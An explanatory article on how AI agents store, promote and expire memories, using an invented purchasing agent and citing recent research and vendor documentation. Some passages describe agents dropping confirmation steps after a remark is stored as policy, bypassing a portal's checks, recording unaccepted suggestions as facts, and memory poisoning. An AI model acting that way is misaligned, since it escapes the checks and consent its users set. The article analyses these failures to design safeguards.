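# Memory lifespan, expiry and reset policies for AI agents

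## What an AI agent remembers and where it is kept

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its next action and then carries it out, usually by calling tools such as a search engine, an email account or a company's ordering system. The model processes one request at a time and keeps nothing between requests except its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, which ordinary use does not change. Anything else an agent appears to remember is text or data that the surrounding software saved earlier and has added to the model's current input.

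Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call the company's Claude models directly, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's guide, developers can also write Claude's earlier replies themselves. The model will carry on from the invented exchange because it has no record of its own to compare it with.

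At each step, a model can read only the text in its context window. Saved text outside the window has no effect on that step. OpenAI measures the window in tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) and counts input, output and reasoning against the same limit. One of its 2024 models had a window of 128,000 tokens.

Both companies also offer to store the history on their own servers. Anthropic's message threads, still in beta, expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns this off, but its "conversation" objects have no such limit. The model still retains nothing between requests, and OpenAI bills the whole earlier chain as input on each new one. But an organisation that uses such a service takes on a retention period that it may not have chosen.

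### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a company's purchasing agent collects quotes, prepares orders and sends them to the right person for approval. The agent's memory holds eight entries. A memory entry is one stored item, consisting of text and metadata such as source, date and owner.

| Entry | Stored text | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Working notes | Order 4471, 40 office chairs: two quotes in, third due Friday. | The agent, 9 March 2026 |
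| Quoted price | Supplier A quotes £110 per office chair. | Supplier's email, 3 March 2026 |
| Approval rule | Orders under £5,000 need one approver. | Purchasing policy, 12 January 2026 |
| Approver's name | M. Hallam approves facilities spending. | Staff directory, 12 January 2026 |
| Portal workaround | Supplier B's portal rejects attachments; email the order form instead. | The agent, 20 February 2026 |
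| Table preference | The finance lead wants comparisons in tables. | Finance lead, 2 February 2026 |
| Packaging goal | Cut packaging costs 10% by 30 June. | Head of operations, 12 January 2026 |
| Supplier ban | Do not buy from Supplier C. | Legal department, 26 January 2026 |

In September an employee asks the agent for another 40 office chairs from Supplier A. The software wrote the relevant memory in March, when the supplier's email arrived. It made an extra request asking the model to pick out anything worth keeping, and the model returned the sentence about the price.

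The software then stored the sentence with its source, date and embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from text. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, the distance between two embeddings measures how related their texts are, and a small distance suggests that they are closely related.

The software then retrieves entries by computing an embedding for the employee's message, comparing it with the embedding of every entry and taking the nearest few. Here those are the quoted price, the approval rule and the approver's name. The software inserts their text into the context window beside the message and the agent's standing instructions. The model reads all of this and drafts an order at £110 a chair, £4,400 in total, for M. Hallam alone to sign.

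Suppose the chairs now cost £130. The order then comes to £5,200, and the single-approver rule does not cover it. The model made no error with the text it had, but that text contained an old price, so its answer about who has to sign was wrong.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the same loop as two equations:

$$m_t = R(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t, \mathcal{Q}), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q})$$

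Here $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the whole memory at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observes, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task, and $R$ is the retrieval procedure, which returns the selected text $m_t$. The policy $\pi$ (the model plus its instructions) produces the action $a_t$. The full memory does not appear in the second equation, so it can affect an action only through what $R$ returns. $R$ can return something it should have left out, as with the chair price, or miss something that mattered. "Do not buy from Supplier C" has little in common with a message about office chairs, so a search by similarity may well miss it even when Supplier C has the cheapest chairs.

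The distance between two embeddings does not measure date, truth or permission. If the store held a March price and a September price for the same chair, the two sentences would be almost equally close to the request. Hu and colleagues describe a maintenance step between writing and retrieval, which they call evolution, where a system may merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and discard entries of little use. That step could have removed the outdated chair price, but nobody had built it. They also point out that some systems retrieve only once, when a task begins. In such a system, a correction made at noon does not reach a task that started at eleven.

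Agents often search a memory store by similarity, but there are other methods. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists keyword search, time filters, walks through a graph of linked facts, and searches directed by a language model. Anthropic's *Memory tool* uses a directory of files. Claude asks to create, read, update or delete a file, the developer's application carries out the operation, and the files persist between sessions. A person can read these files, which helps somewhat in deciding what to keep.

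### Three places of storage

Interaction memory is what the agent keeps only for the current session, meaning one continuous interaction or task. It includes the transcript, the results of tool calls and the working notes for order 4471. The agent may lose some of this before the session ends. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes short-term memory as a time-ordered log of the session, and the software has to drop or compress the oldest items once the context window is full.

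The long-term store is the database or set of files from which the agent reads in later sessions, and promotion means copying something into it from interaction memory. Hu and colleagues model interaction memory and the long-term store as a single container, in which short-term and long-term memory differ only in when the software writes and reads. In software built this way, working notes stay in the store after the order closes unless someone has written a rule to remove them.

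The third place is the model's weights. In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term implicit memory for the facts, common sense and associations that a model picked up in training. These can also go out of date, but a company that rents a model can do very little about it. Han and colleagues compare the options and rate external stores strongest on provenance (the record of where an entry came from), permissions and deletion logs. They rate memory inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion, since correcting it may require further editing of the weights or retraining. A fact in the weights can't be given an expiry date the way a database row can, so in practice a policy on memory lifespan covers only the other two places.

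The vocabulary in this field can mislead newcomers. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "short-term memory" for the cache of intermediate results that a model builds while reading its input, and it does not cover agent-level stores. Hu and colleagues complain that papers on "agent memory" differ drastically in their implementations and assumptions.

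### Events, facts and ways of working

Most writers divide long-term memory into three types, using terms from psychology that *PlugMem* (2026) traces to work by Endel Tulving in 1972 and Larry Squire in 2004. Episodic memory records events. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* gives the example of a task in which one software library ran out of memory on a 5 GB file and another library solved the problem. Semantic memory holds facts that aren't tied to a particular event, such as a user's requirement that all database queries go to read-only copies. Procedural memory holds plans, scripts and routines that worked before.

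The second and third kinds often develop from the first. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into the rule that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days can have an express replacement. The example is meant to show the types working together, but it also shows a hazard, because the agent generalised the rule from past cases and the company may never have decided on it, yet once stored it reads exactly like a policy. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on stored state, notes that the usual methods of condensing memory discard the record of where a fact came from, which an agent needs most when somebody later disputes the fact.

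In the purchasing agent's store, the quoted price is episodic, the approval rule and the approver's name are semantic, and the portal workaround is procedural. The other long-term entries fit these categories less well. Ding and colleagues separate preferences from plain facts because an agent weighs a fact but applies a preference as a standing instruction. They warn that preferences can widen with use, so that over many sessions a liking for fast checkout becomes permission to skip purchase confirmation. The supplier ban is a prohibition, and the packaging goal is a stored objective, which gives the agent something to pursue rather than a description.

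Ding and colleagues call this property actionability, and sort items into evidence, preferences, policies, skills and commitments that the agent will execute. The damage from a wrong entry depends on its category, but most current software barely distinguishes these categories. Facts, skills and records of events are often the same kind of text in the same store, with at most a tag to tell them apart. Han and colleagues trace many memory failures to collapsing different types into one vector store or one summary.

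### Keeping everything, or nothing

If the company keeps all eight entries forever, most of them will eventually cause mistakes. The working notes will still show order 4471 as open long after the chairs have arrived, so the agent may chase a supplier for a quote nobody needs, or buy the chairs twice. If the £5,000 threshold changes, orders will have too few signatures or too many. If M. Hallam moves to another department, approval requests will go to the wrong person. If Supplier B repairs its portal, the agent will keep emailing order forms, bypassing any checks the portal performs.

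In July, the agent could still be following the packaging goal and sacrificing quality for cheaper boxes. Since the stored text doesn't include a year, the agent could just as easily assume the deadline is next June. The date in the metadata prevents this confusion only if the software inserts it along with the text. The ban may need to stay in place for years, but if the legal department lifts it, the agent will keep turning down a legitimate supplier, and probably nobody will notice. The table preference does little harm, however old it is.

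Storing too much also causes problems. Han and colleagues list noise, privacy risk and poorer retrieval as the results of letting memories accumulate without limit. Ding and colleagues cite long-running tests in which systems built to learn from experience ended up performing worse than a baseline with no memory.

Ding and colleagues grant that an agent that keeps nothing is safe in a narrow sense, since no expired permission or poisoned note can survive the end of a task, but they call it useless for work that runs over months. Without memory, the purchasing agent would ask who approves facilities spending before every order and upload attachments to a broken portal every time. It would also buy from Supplier C whenever an employee forgot to mention the ban. Forgetting the ban does far more harm than presenting a comparison in paragraphs instead of a table, so neither "keep" nor "forget"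 is a sensible default for the whole store.

### What researchers have studied least

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, collected 218 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that output rose steeply in 2025. More of the research deals with writing and retrieving memory entries than with auditing or forgetting them. Ding and colleagues labelled 435 works by the stages they deal with, allowing several labels per work, and found retrieval in 269, writing in 200, auditing in 88 and forgetting in 66. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that bad state had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Seventy-two dealt with authority, meaning who or what permits an entry to influence an action.

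These counts come from a set of papers that the surveyors chose and labelled themselves, which they call a scoped map rather than a census. The imbalance is still hard to dismiss, because most of their search rounds looked for the neglected subjects, which should have made the gap look smaller than it is. The labels also held up fairly well when a second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first labels, with agreement of 0.82 on the stages. The gap is narrowing. The share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though rollback alone stayed under 10%.

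Other recent papers report the same neglect. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes most earlier systems as flat collections of entries, designed with more attention to writing and reading than to principled removal. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks rarely test whether an agent forgets on request, and introduces a benchmark that it tentatively describes as the first devoted to this. Both papers propose a remedy for the gap they describe, which gives their authors a reason to stress it, so the survey's counts are better evidence.

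Ding and colleagues consider the objection that rollback may be rare because most agent memory is disposable and a wrong preference needs only overwriting. They accept this where the memory is short-lived or inconsequential, but not where an agent keeps an entry and acts on it in ways that matter. The objection applies to the purchasing agent's table preference and, once the order closes, its working notes, but not to an approval rule that decides who signs for £5,000 of the company's money.

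## Keeping temporary interaction memory apart from long-term storage

A purchasing agent needs its approval rule for as long as the company buys things, but it needs its working notes on an order only until the order arrives. If both go into one store, somebody has to find and remove the notes later. It is easier to keep the notes in a separate temporary store from the start. This requires a different write permission for each store and a deliberate step that copies the few things worth keeping into long-term storage.

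### Who may write where

The agent needs free access to interaction memory because it writes there constantly, and much of that material is half-finished or out of date within the hour. The long-term store needs stricter rules. The agent may read it and propose entries, but only a separate promotion process has the credentials to write to it. This is a much stronger safeguard than telling the model not to save temporary details, because the database rejects unauthorized writes even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

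AgeMem, the system in *Agentic Memory* (2026), gives a model six memory tools. Three change the long-term store (add, update and delete), and three work on the current context (retrieve, summarise and filter). A company could use the same division but give its agent only the context tools.

Each long-term entry also needs a scope, which determines who can read and change it. The table preference belongs to one user, the finance lead. The packaging goal belongs to a project, the supplier ban to the whole organisation, and the portal workaround to this one agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of control in its five requirements for governing memory. It calls for every write to be authorised and for retrieval to be limited to the principal, the person or system on whose behalf the agent is acting. A table preference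 with the wrong scope would only annoy people, but if one buyer's request to skip purchase confirmations were given organisation-wide scope, it would change how everyone's orders go through.

The end of a session is usually the best time to promote memories to long-term storage, because by then later messages have corrected earlier ones and the agent knows how the task turned out. Some information, such as a new supplier ban, needs to be promoted immediately because agents in the middle of other tasks need it. Sessions can also crash or stop without a clear ending, so the software needs a timeout after which it treats an inactive session as finished.

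### Five tests for promotion

Many systems decide what to store based only on whether the information will matter in a later session. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells a model to store anything belonging to an ongoing project, recurring goal, preference or constraint, and to drop what is trivial or one-off. The £110 chair price would probably pass this test, even though it later misled the agent in September.

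Who said it? The purchasing policy can set an approval threshold and a supplier can't, however clearly the supplier's email states one. Automatic checks tend to measure something narrower. A-MAC, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, built at the software company Workday, gives each candidate $m$ a score:

$$S(m) = w_1 U(m) + w_2 C(m) + w_3 N(m) + w_4 R(m) + w_5 T(m)$$

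The five signals are expected usefulness ($U$), confidence ($C$), novelty compared with the existing store ($N$), recency ($R$) and type of content ($T$). Their weights add up to one, and the software admits a candidate if its score reaches a threshold $\theta$. Confidence measures how closely the candidate's wording matches something in the conversation, so it catches details the model invented, but not a false statement that somebody actually made or a true one from somebody with no authority to make it.

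Evidence is strongest for asking whether an entry is a fact, a rule or a goal. Zhang and colleagues tested A-MAC on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, using F1, a score that combines precision (the share of admitted entries that deserved admission) with recall (the share of deserving entries that were admitted). Removing the type signal cut F1 from 0.583 to 0.476, while removing any other signal lowered it by at most 0.028. The ranking of the signals is easier to trust than the scores, because the paper also reports 0.482 for personal conversations and 0.338 for professional ones within the same test set, which is hard to reconcile with 0.583 overall. A-MAC's types mostly separate lasting preferences from passing states. A purchasing agent needs finer labels, closer to those in a prompt for the memory library LangMem that appears in the benchmark paper *When Memory Becomes Authority*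 (2026): fact, preference, intention, rule or other.

Before saving a fact to long-term storage, an agent can check whether an authoritative source already holds it. If the staff directory lists who approves facilities spending, copying the name into memory creates a second version that nobody maintains. The memory entry can point to the directory instead. This requires an extra tool call, and the agent has to stop or ask a person when the directory is unavailable. None of A-MAC's signals covers this check.

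An entry isn't ready for promotion to long-term storage until someone can say what would end it, which may be a date, an event or a decision by a named person. How long each kind of entry should last is a separate question.

These tests work better as separate conditions than as parts of a weighted sum. In a sum, a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on another, so an unverified claim can enter long-term storage if it is useful enough.

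| Entry | Kind, and who said it | Can the agent look it up? | What ends it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working notes | Task record; the agent | Yes, in the ordering system | Order 4471 closes | Leave in interaction memory |
| Quoted price | Fact; Supplier A | Only by asking the supplier | The quote lapses | Promote as a past quote with its date; get a new price before ordering |
| Approval rule | Rule; purchasing policy | Yes, in the policy | The policy changes | Promote a pointer to the policy, without the £5,000 figure |
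| Approver's name | Fact; staff directory | Yes, in the directory | The role changes hands | Promote a pointer to the directory, without the name |
| Portal workaround | Way of working; the agent | Only by trying the portal | Supplier B repairs the portal | Promote once a buyer approves it, marked as the agent's own observation |
| Table preference | Preference; finance lead | No | The finance lead changes it | Promote for that user only |
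| Packaging goal | Goal; head of operations | No | 30 June 2026 | Promote with the year, the owner and the end date |
| Supplier ban | Rule; legal department | No | Legal lifts it | Promote for the whole organisation; only legal may change it |

Since a search by similarity may miss the supplier ban, the software should also load it before every choice of supplier.

With these decisions applied, the agent handles September's order differently. It finds a dated quote, asks Supplier A for a new one and learns that a chair now costs £130. It then reads the current policy, sees that the £5,200 total is over the single-approver limit, and looks up who has to sign.

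### How passing remarks become permanent

Suppose the finance lead is covering for a colleague for two weeks and writes, "For now, send me every order from the Leeds office." The software uses a model to extract short, durable facts from the conversation, and the model returns "The finance lead approves orders from the Leeds office," which turns temporary cover into a standing arrangement.

*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) attributes such losses to developers tuning memory software for fewer tokens, faster responses and better retrieval, goals that all reward dropping hedges, attributions and dates. The paper cites work by Kwon in which 55% of memory writes drawn from conversational hearsay lost the wording that showed how far to trust the claim, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. An agent that reads office chat probably loses such wording more often than one that reads only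 contracts.

The progressive tense can show that a fact is temporary, but it may be lost more easily than a phrase like "for now". *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) tested whether memory writing preserves the signs of time in a user's words, and found that when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the memories, it dropped the progressive tense more often than it dropped explicit time phrases. "Priya is handling the Leeds orders" can become "Priya handles the Leeds orders", and a reviewer looking for missing qualifiers would see nothing wrong.

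An agent's suggestions can also end up in long-term storage as facts, even if the user never accepted them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after replaying conversation histories to them. Of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted, 86–100% were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user. When a stored proposal had limits on its scope, OpenJarvis preserved them only 4–11% of the time, and when the user had revised something, Hermes kept the outdated value in 27–47% of cases. The first two figures cover only proposals already in the store, so they don't show how often proposals get stored. If the purchasing agent suggests splitting an order in two to stay under £5,000 and the employee never replies, the store could still record order-splitting as company practice.

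An agent should ask the user before it stores a preference inferred from behaviour as a rule. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) discusses a user who asks what to invest in. A stored note about the user's past experience with bitcoin is useful background, but it doesn't establish a current preference or show that bitcoin would suit a new investment. Similarly, if a buyer chose the cheapest quote three times, the agent knows about those purchases but not whether the buyer always wants the cheapest quote.

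Relative dates cause a simpler problem. In the working notes, the third quote is listed as "due Friday", which on 9 March 2026 meant 13 March. A week later, it would mean 20 March. The software should convert "today", "Friday" and "next month" into full dates when it writes the entry, while it still has a record of when the speaker used them.

Better extraction prompts should help with all of this. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) compares an ordinary prompt with one that tells the model to keep words such as "probably" and never to make a tentative claim sound more certain. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark, has fuller writing rules, which require clarifying ambiguous pronouns in brackets, keeping conditions, durations and exceptions, and never recording a plan as something done. Even so, the speaker, the status and the end date belong in separate fields, because software can refuse to promote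 an entry with an empty field but can't reliably detect when a sentence leaves out one of these details.

Text from outside the company carries a further risk. If the software doesn't check where the text came from, it may save it as if the user had endorsed it. Lin and colleagues treat this as the central security question when an agent writes to memory.

### When a temporary instruction replaces a lasting one

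Temporary information does more damage when it replaces a durable entry than when it is stored beside one. *LifeFuse-Mem* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a standing policy to ask for confirmation before it acts on outside systems. During one debugging session, the user tells it to skip confirmations because everything is running in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. If the memory system stores that instruction as an update to the policy, the agent stops asking in later sessions too.

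LifeFuse-Mem is an add-on memory for language models that compresses history into a small grid of numbers instead of storing separate text entries. It divides the grid into two halves. Any input can change one half, while the other changes mostly for input that the system classes as permanent, a distinction it learns from labels in the training data. The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, and compared LifeFuse-Mem mainly with δ-Mem, which has the same kind of grid without the division. The purpose-built test had 1,000 episodes. In each one, the system first received permanent facts, then temporary facts that contradicted some of them, and then questions about both.

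To separate overwriting from plain failure to learn, Zhao and colleagues looked only at the conflicting permanent facts that a system had answered correctly before the temporary ones arrived. If $A$ is the set of those facts and $R$ is the set of facts that the system answered correctly after the temporary writes, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}$$

In this test, every answer that did not retain the long-term value gave a temporary value instead, so the overwrite rate is one minus the retention rate. The overwrite rate fell from 42.3% with δ-Mem to 36.3% with LifeFuse-Mem on Qwen3-4B, and from 39.7% to 30.6% on SmolLM3-3B. LoRA-Mem, the best alternative on Qwen3-4B, had a rate of 39.0%, 2.7 points higher than LifeFuse-Mem.

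These numbers are weak evidence of retention. Every system's accuracy across all the permanent questions stayed near 20%, which is about what guessing would achieve on the questions about conflicting facts, since those offered five candidate answers. The models may have learned very few of the facts. LifeFuse-Mem also answered permanent questions partly from a copy of its memory saved before the temporary writes, and the software identified those questions for it, so some of its retention comes from that copy.

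The most useful result came from training without the labels, which raised overwriting back to 41.3% and 40.6%, close to δ-Mem's figures or slightly above them. Dividing the memory did little unless the system also learned which input was temporary, and Zhao and colleagues leave learning this from unlabelled conversations to future work. A company with a text store has an easier job, because it can keep the sandbox instruction in the session and deny the promotion process permission to replace an organisation-wide rule with one user's remark.

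### The split in Google's and OpenSearch's software

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of libraries for building agents, provides separate services for short-term and long-term memory. ADK's *Memory*, a page of its documentation, describes the session and its state as short-term memory for one chat, and the MemoryService as a searchable archive that may cover many chats. Developers control what moves from the session to the archive through three calls. One submits a completed session, another submits recent events from a session still in progress, and a third writes specific entries. The third, which not every memory service supports, suits promotion tests because the developer's code can check each candidate entry and submit only those that pass.

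The same page shows how to automate the step with a few lines of code that submit the session after each agent run. If the developer has connected Memory Bank, a managed Google service, a language model then extracts what it classifies as meaningful and merges it with existing memories. This is convenient, but nobody has considered who supplied the information or when it should expire.

ADK's *State* describes another way to store data durably. Session state consists of named values, and a prefix on the name determines how long a value lasts. A value with no prefix belongs to the current session, and one that begins with "temp:" disappears once the agent has answered the current request. The prefix "user:" shares a value across all of one user's sessions, and "app:" shares it across every user of the application. Both survive a restart if the database is persistent. A developer who writes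 "user:skip_confirmation" instead of "skip_confirmation" then makes a lasting change without touching the MemoryService, so code reviewers should look for those two prefixes. None of the four scopes covers a project, so the company would have to define its own for the packaging goal.

OpenSearch, an open-source search and database system, keeps an agent's memory in a container. OpenSearch's *Agentic memory* divides this memory into sessions, working memory, long-term memory, and a history that logs every addition, update and deletion. The "infer" setting controls whether a language model extracts facts and preferences from messages for long-term storage. It is off by default, which leaves raw messages in working memory. Namespaces tag entries by user, session or agent, so a search can be limited to one user's entries. However, the documentation leaves access control to the container's owner,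 and without it, a search that omits the user's identifier could return every user's entries.

Deleting a session doesn't always delete its working memories. According to OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention*, memories accumulate indefinitely by default, and the feature that removes them automatically is still experimental. That feature deletes a session's working memories before deleting the session, but manually deleting a session leaves them in place, and they remain indefinitely if their container has no retention policy.

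### Losing a rule halfway through a task

An agent can also stop following a rule while it is still working on the task that needs it. Suppose the software loads the ban on Supplier C at the start of a long order. Sixty emails later, Supplier C makes the lowest offer, and the agent accepts. In *Remember When It Matters*, a study from Meta, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this behavioural state decay, in which information that should shape the next action stops doing so, even though it may still be in the context window.

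The proposed remedy is a second model, a memory agent, that monitors the working agent. At each step it reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own bank of notes. The bank holds stable facts and requirements, a record of what the working agent has tried, and a summary of progress that the working agent never receives. The memory agent updates the bank, then either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next input or adds nothing.

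Wu and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent throughout.

| Benchmark | Working agent | Success alone | With the memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
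| τ²-Bench, 278 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench, 278 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Opus's gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to two tasks out of 85, which could easily be luck. Sonnet's gains are larger, but Sonnet was getting advice from a stronger model. In a follow-up comparison on τ²-Bench, a version without the bank, in which Opus only watched and advised, reached 60.8%, against 61.2% for the full system. Having a second model watch and advise may therefore explain most of the average improvement. With the bank, success rose from 62% to 78% on airline tasks but fell from 66.7% to 57.9% on telecoms tasks. Showing Sonnet the entire bank at every step worked less well, at 58.6%.

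In one airline case, a customer claimed Gold status, but a database lookup showed an ordinary membership. The agent paid compensation based on the claim when it worked alone, but with the memory agent it received a reminder to rely on the verified record. The reminders sometimes presented a guess with too much confidence. When Wu and colleagues used a smaller model as the memory agent on another set of tasks, it slightly lowered the average score until they trained it for the job.

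The purchasing agent can use a simpler version of this. The software keeps a short list of the order's constraints outside the transcript, where summarising can't remove it, and shows it to the model before any step that sends an order or commits money. In the Meta study, successful reminders often came just before such a step. The software deletes the list when the order closes.

### The detail that strict promotion throws away

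Strict promotion can discard useful details because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. When Zhang and colleagues raised A-MAC's threshold from 0.55 to 0.70, the share of entries worth keeping that it admitted fell from 94% to 44%. Precision also slipped from 0.41 to 0.38, so the stricter setting threw out good and bad entries alike. A company might take a long time to notice such losses, because a discarded fact leaves nothing to show that it would have been useful.

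Keeping session transcripts for a while lets a company correct many mistakes in an agent's long-term memory. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Sessions overview* describes sessions as "definitive sources" for long-term memory, while an extracted memory is only a model's interpretation of a session. Suppose a buyer discovers in April that the agent has forgotten Supplier A's discount on orders of fifty chairs or more. If the March transcript still exists, the company can correct the test that rejected the discount and run the extraction again. The agent should not be able to search the transcripts. Otherwise it could still retrieve every remark the tests rejected, and the transcripts would become a second long-term store with no tests. Transcripts also hold more personal information than the memories extracted from them, which is a reason to keep them only briefly.

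Some details will turn out to matter after the transcript is gone. The harm from a memory error depends on the entry, but F1 counts every entry the same. Losing the table preference does little harm, but an agent that wrongly stores a colleague's guess about the approval limit may send out orders that nobody had the authority to approve. The company can store preferences readily and be strict about storing anything that grants permission or commits money.

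## Deciding how long each kind of memory should last

The chair price that the purchasing agent stored may be wrong within weeks, but the approver's name will probably stay right for a year or more. A single lifespan for both would keep the price too long or discard the name too soon. Developers limit how long an entry lasts with a fixed period, a period that is extended each time the agent uses the entry, a score that falls with age, a cap on the size of the store, or an event that ends the entry. Many systems combine several of these methods.

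### Fixed periods

Developers usually call a fixed retention period time-to-live, or TTL. The software records when it wrote an entry and deletes it a set number of days later. Anyone can work out in advance when an entry will be deleted, and a mistake can't stay in the store beyond that period, however it got there.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a memory service for agents called AgentCore. AWS's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* describes two failures that a limit on how long memories last might have prevented. A customer support agent treated a billing dispute as active four months after it was resolved, and another agent kept giving deployment advice from a runbook (a written procedure for operating a system) that had been replaced.

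A TTL doesn't depend on whether an entry is still true or useful, so AWS suggests different periods for different kinds of memory: 30–60 days for session summaries, 6–12 months for facts and preferences, and possibly no limit for learned procedures. That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the runbook, although AWS does advise checking procedures as they change. The categories are also too broad for a purchasing agent. Once extracted, a price and a role-holder's name both count as facts, but the price may stay correct for two months and the name for two years.

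### Scores that fall with age

Many research systems give each entry a score that falls gradually, and remove the entry when the score crosses a threshold. A common formula comes from *MemoryBank* (2023), which describes a memory system for AI companions:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

Here $R$ is retention, $t$ is the time in days and $S$ is the strength of the memory. If the software drops entries when $R$ falls below 0.1, an entry lasts $S \ln 10$ days, which is 2.3 days when $S = 1$ and 11.5 days when $S = 5$.

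A gradual score lets the software rank a recent price above an older one before either has expired, which a plain cut-off doesn't. However, the formula comes from the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how quickly people forget, and that rate is unrelated to how quickly suppliers change their prices. *MemoryBank* gives a more modest reason for forgetting: it makes an AI companion seem more natural.

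An exponential curve also falls fastest at the start. This is wrong for a quote that a supplier has guaranteed for 30 days, because the quote is as good on day 20 as on day one. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, adopt a more flexible curve, the Weibull function, which engineers also use to model how long machine parts last:

$$w = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

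The scale $\eta$ is a number of days and $\kappa$ sets the shape. At $t = \eta$ the score is always 0.37. With $\eta$ at 30 days, the curves differ as follows:

| Age of entry | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 15 days | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 30 days | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 60 days | 0.24 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |

Setting $\kappa$ to 1 gives the exponential curve again. A lower value suits material such as chat remarks, most of which stop mattering within days while a few matter for months. A higher value keeps the score near 1 until $t$ nears $\eta$, then drops it sharply, so the curve approaches a fixed TTL as $\kappa$ grows. Someone still has to choose $\eta$, and Lam and colleagues' framework is conceptual, with no experiments to guide that choice. They count $t$ from an entry's last successful retrieval, not from when the software wrote it,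 so each successful retrieval restarts the decay.

### Extension on use

In MemoryBank's rule, each use resets $t$ to zero and raises $S$ by one. Gupta and Hsu (2026), in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, built this rule into a talking toy for children. They counted $t$ in days since the last use, started $S$ at 1 and dropped memories below a threshold. Their tests didn't simulate the passage of time, so the results provide no evidence on whether the rule works.

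Extension on use assumes that an entry in regular use must be worth keeping. But a similarity search retrieves a former approver's name as readily as a current one. Suppose the agent has used M. Hallam's name for 20 orders when Hallam moves to another department. $S$ is now 21, so the entry's score would take 48 days to fall to 0.1 if the agent stopped reading it. But with each new order, the agent retrieves the name, sends a request to the wrong person and extends the entry's life again. The more often the agent reads a wrong entry, the more damage the entry does and the longer extension on use keeps it.

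*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) slows this growth with a logarithm:

$$S = \max\left(S_{\min},\ \alpha \log(1+a) + \beta\iota + \gamma_c\gamma + \delta\varepsilon\right)$$

The number of reads is $a$, and the other terms are importance ($\iota$), confirmations ($\gamma$) and emotional salience ($\varepsilon$), each with its own weight. The first nine reads add as much strength as the next ninety. An entry moves from active to warm, cold, archived and forgotten as its retention falls past 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. If $S$ were 30 days, the entry would leave the active state after a week, be archived after 48 days and be forgotten after 90. Counting confirmations is an improvement, but a wrong entry still gains strength from every read.

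The scoring formula in AWS's lifecycle guide has a similar weakness:

$$\text{score} = 0.4\,e^{-\lambda d_c} + 0.35\,e^{-\lambda d_a} + 0.25\min(n/50,\ 1)$$

Here $d_c$ is days since creation, $d_a$ is days since the last read and $n$ is the number of reads. By default $\lambda$ is about 0.0268, and entries scoring below 0.3 become candidates for merging or deletion. An entry that the agent has read 50 times, including today, scores at least 0.60, however old it is. Even a very old entry with that many reads would have to go unread for about 73 days before its score fell to 0.3. A separate TTL would eventually remove it, unless the company had set no TTL for procedures, an option AWS suggests considering. An entry that the agent never reads falls to 0.3 after about 34 days, if the software treats its creation as its last read. An obscure but important ban could easily go unread for that long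 and become a candidate for merging or deletion.

What happens after an agent reads a memory is better evidence of whether to keep it than the fact that it was read. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which a user's approval strengthens the memory behind an answer, an objection weakens it, and silence leaves it to decay as usual. This would help if the person who wrongly received an approval request complained to the agent, but not if they forwarded the email to the right colleague without telling the agent.

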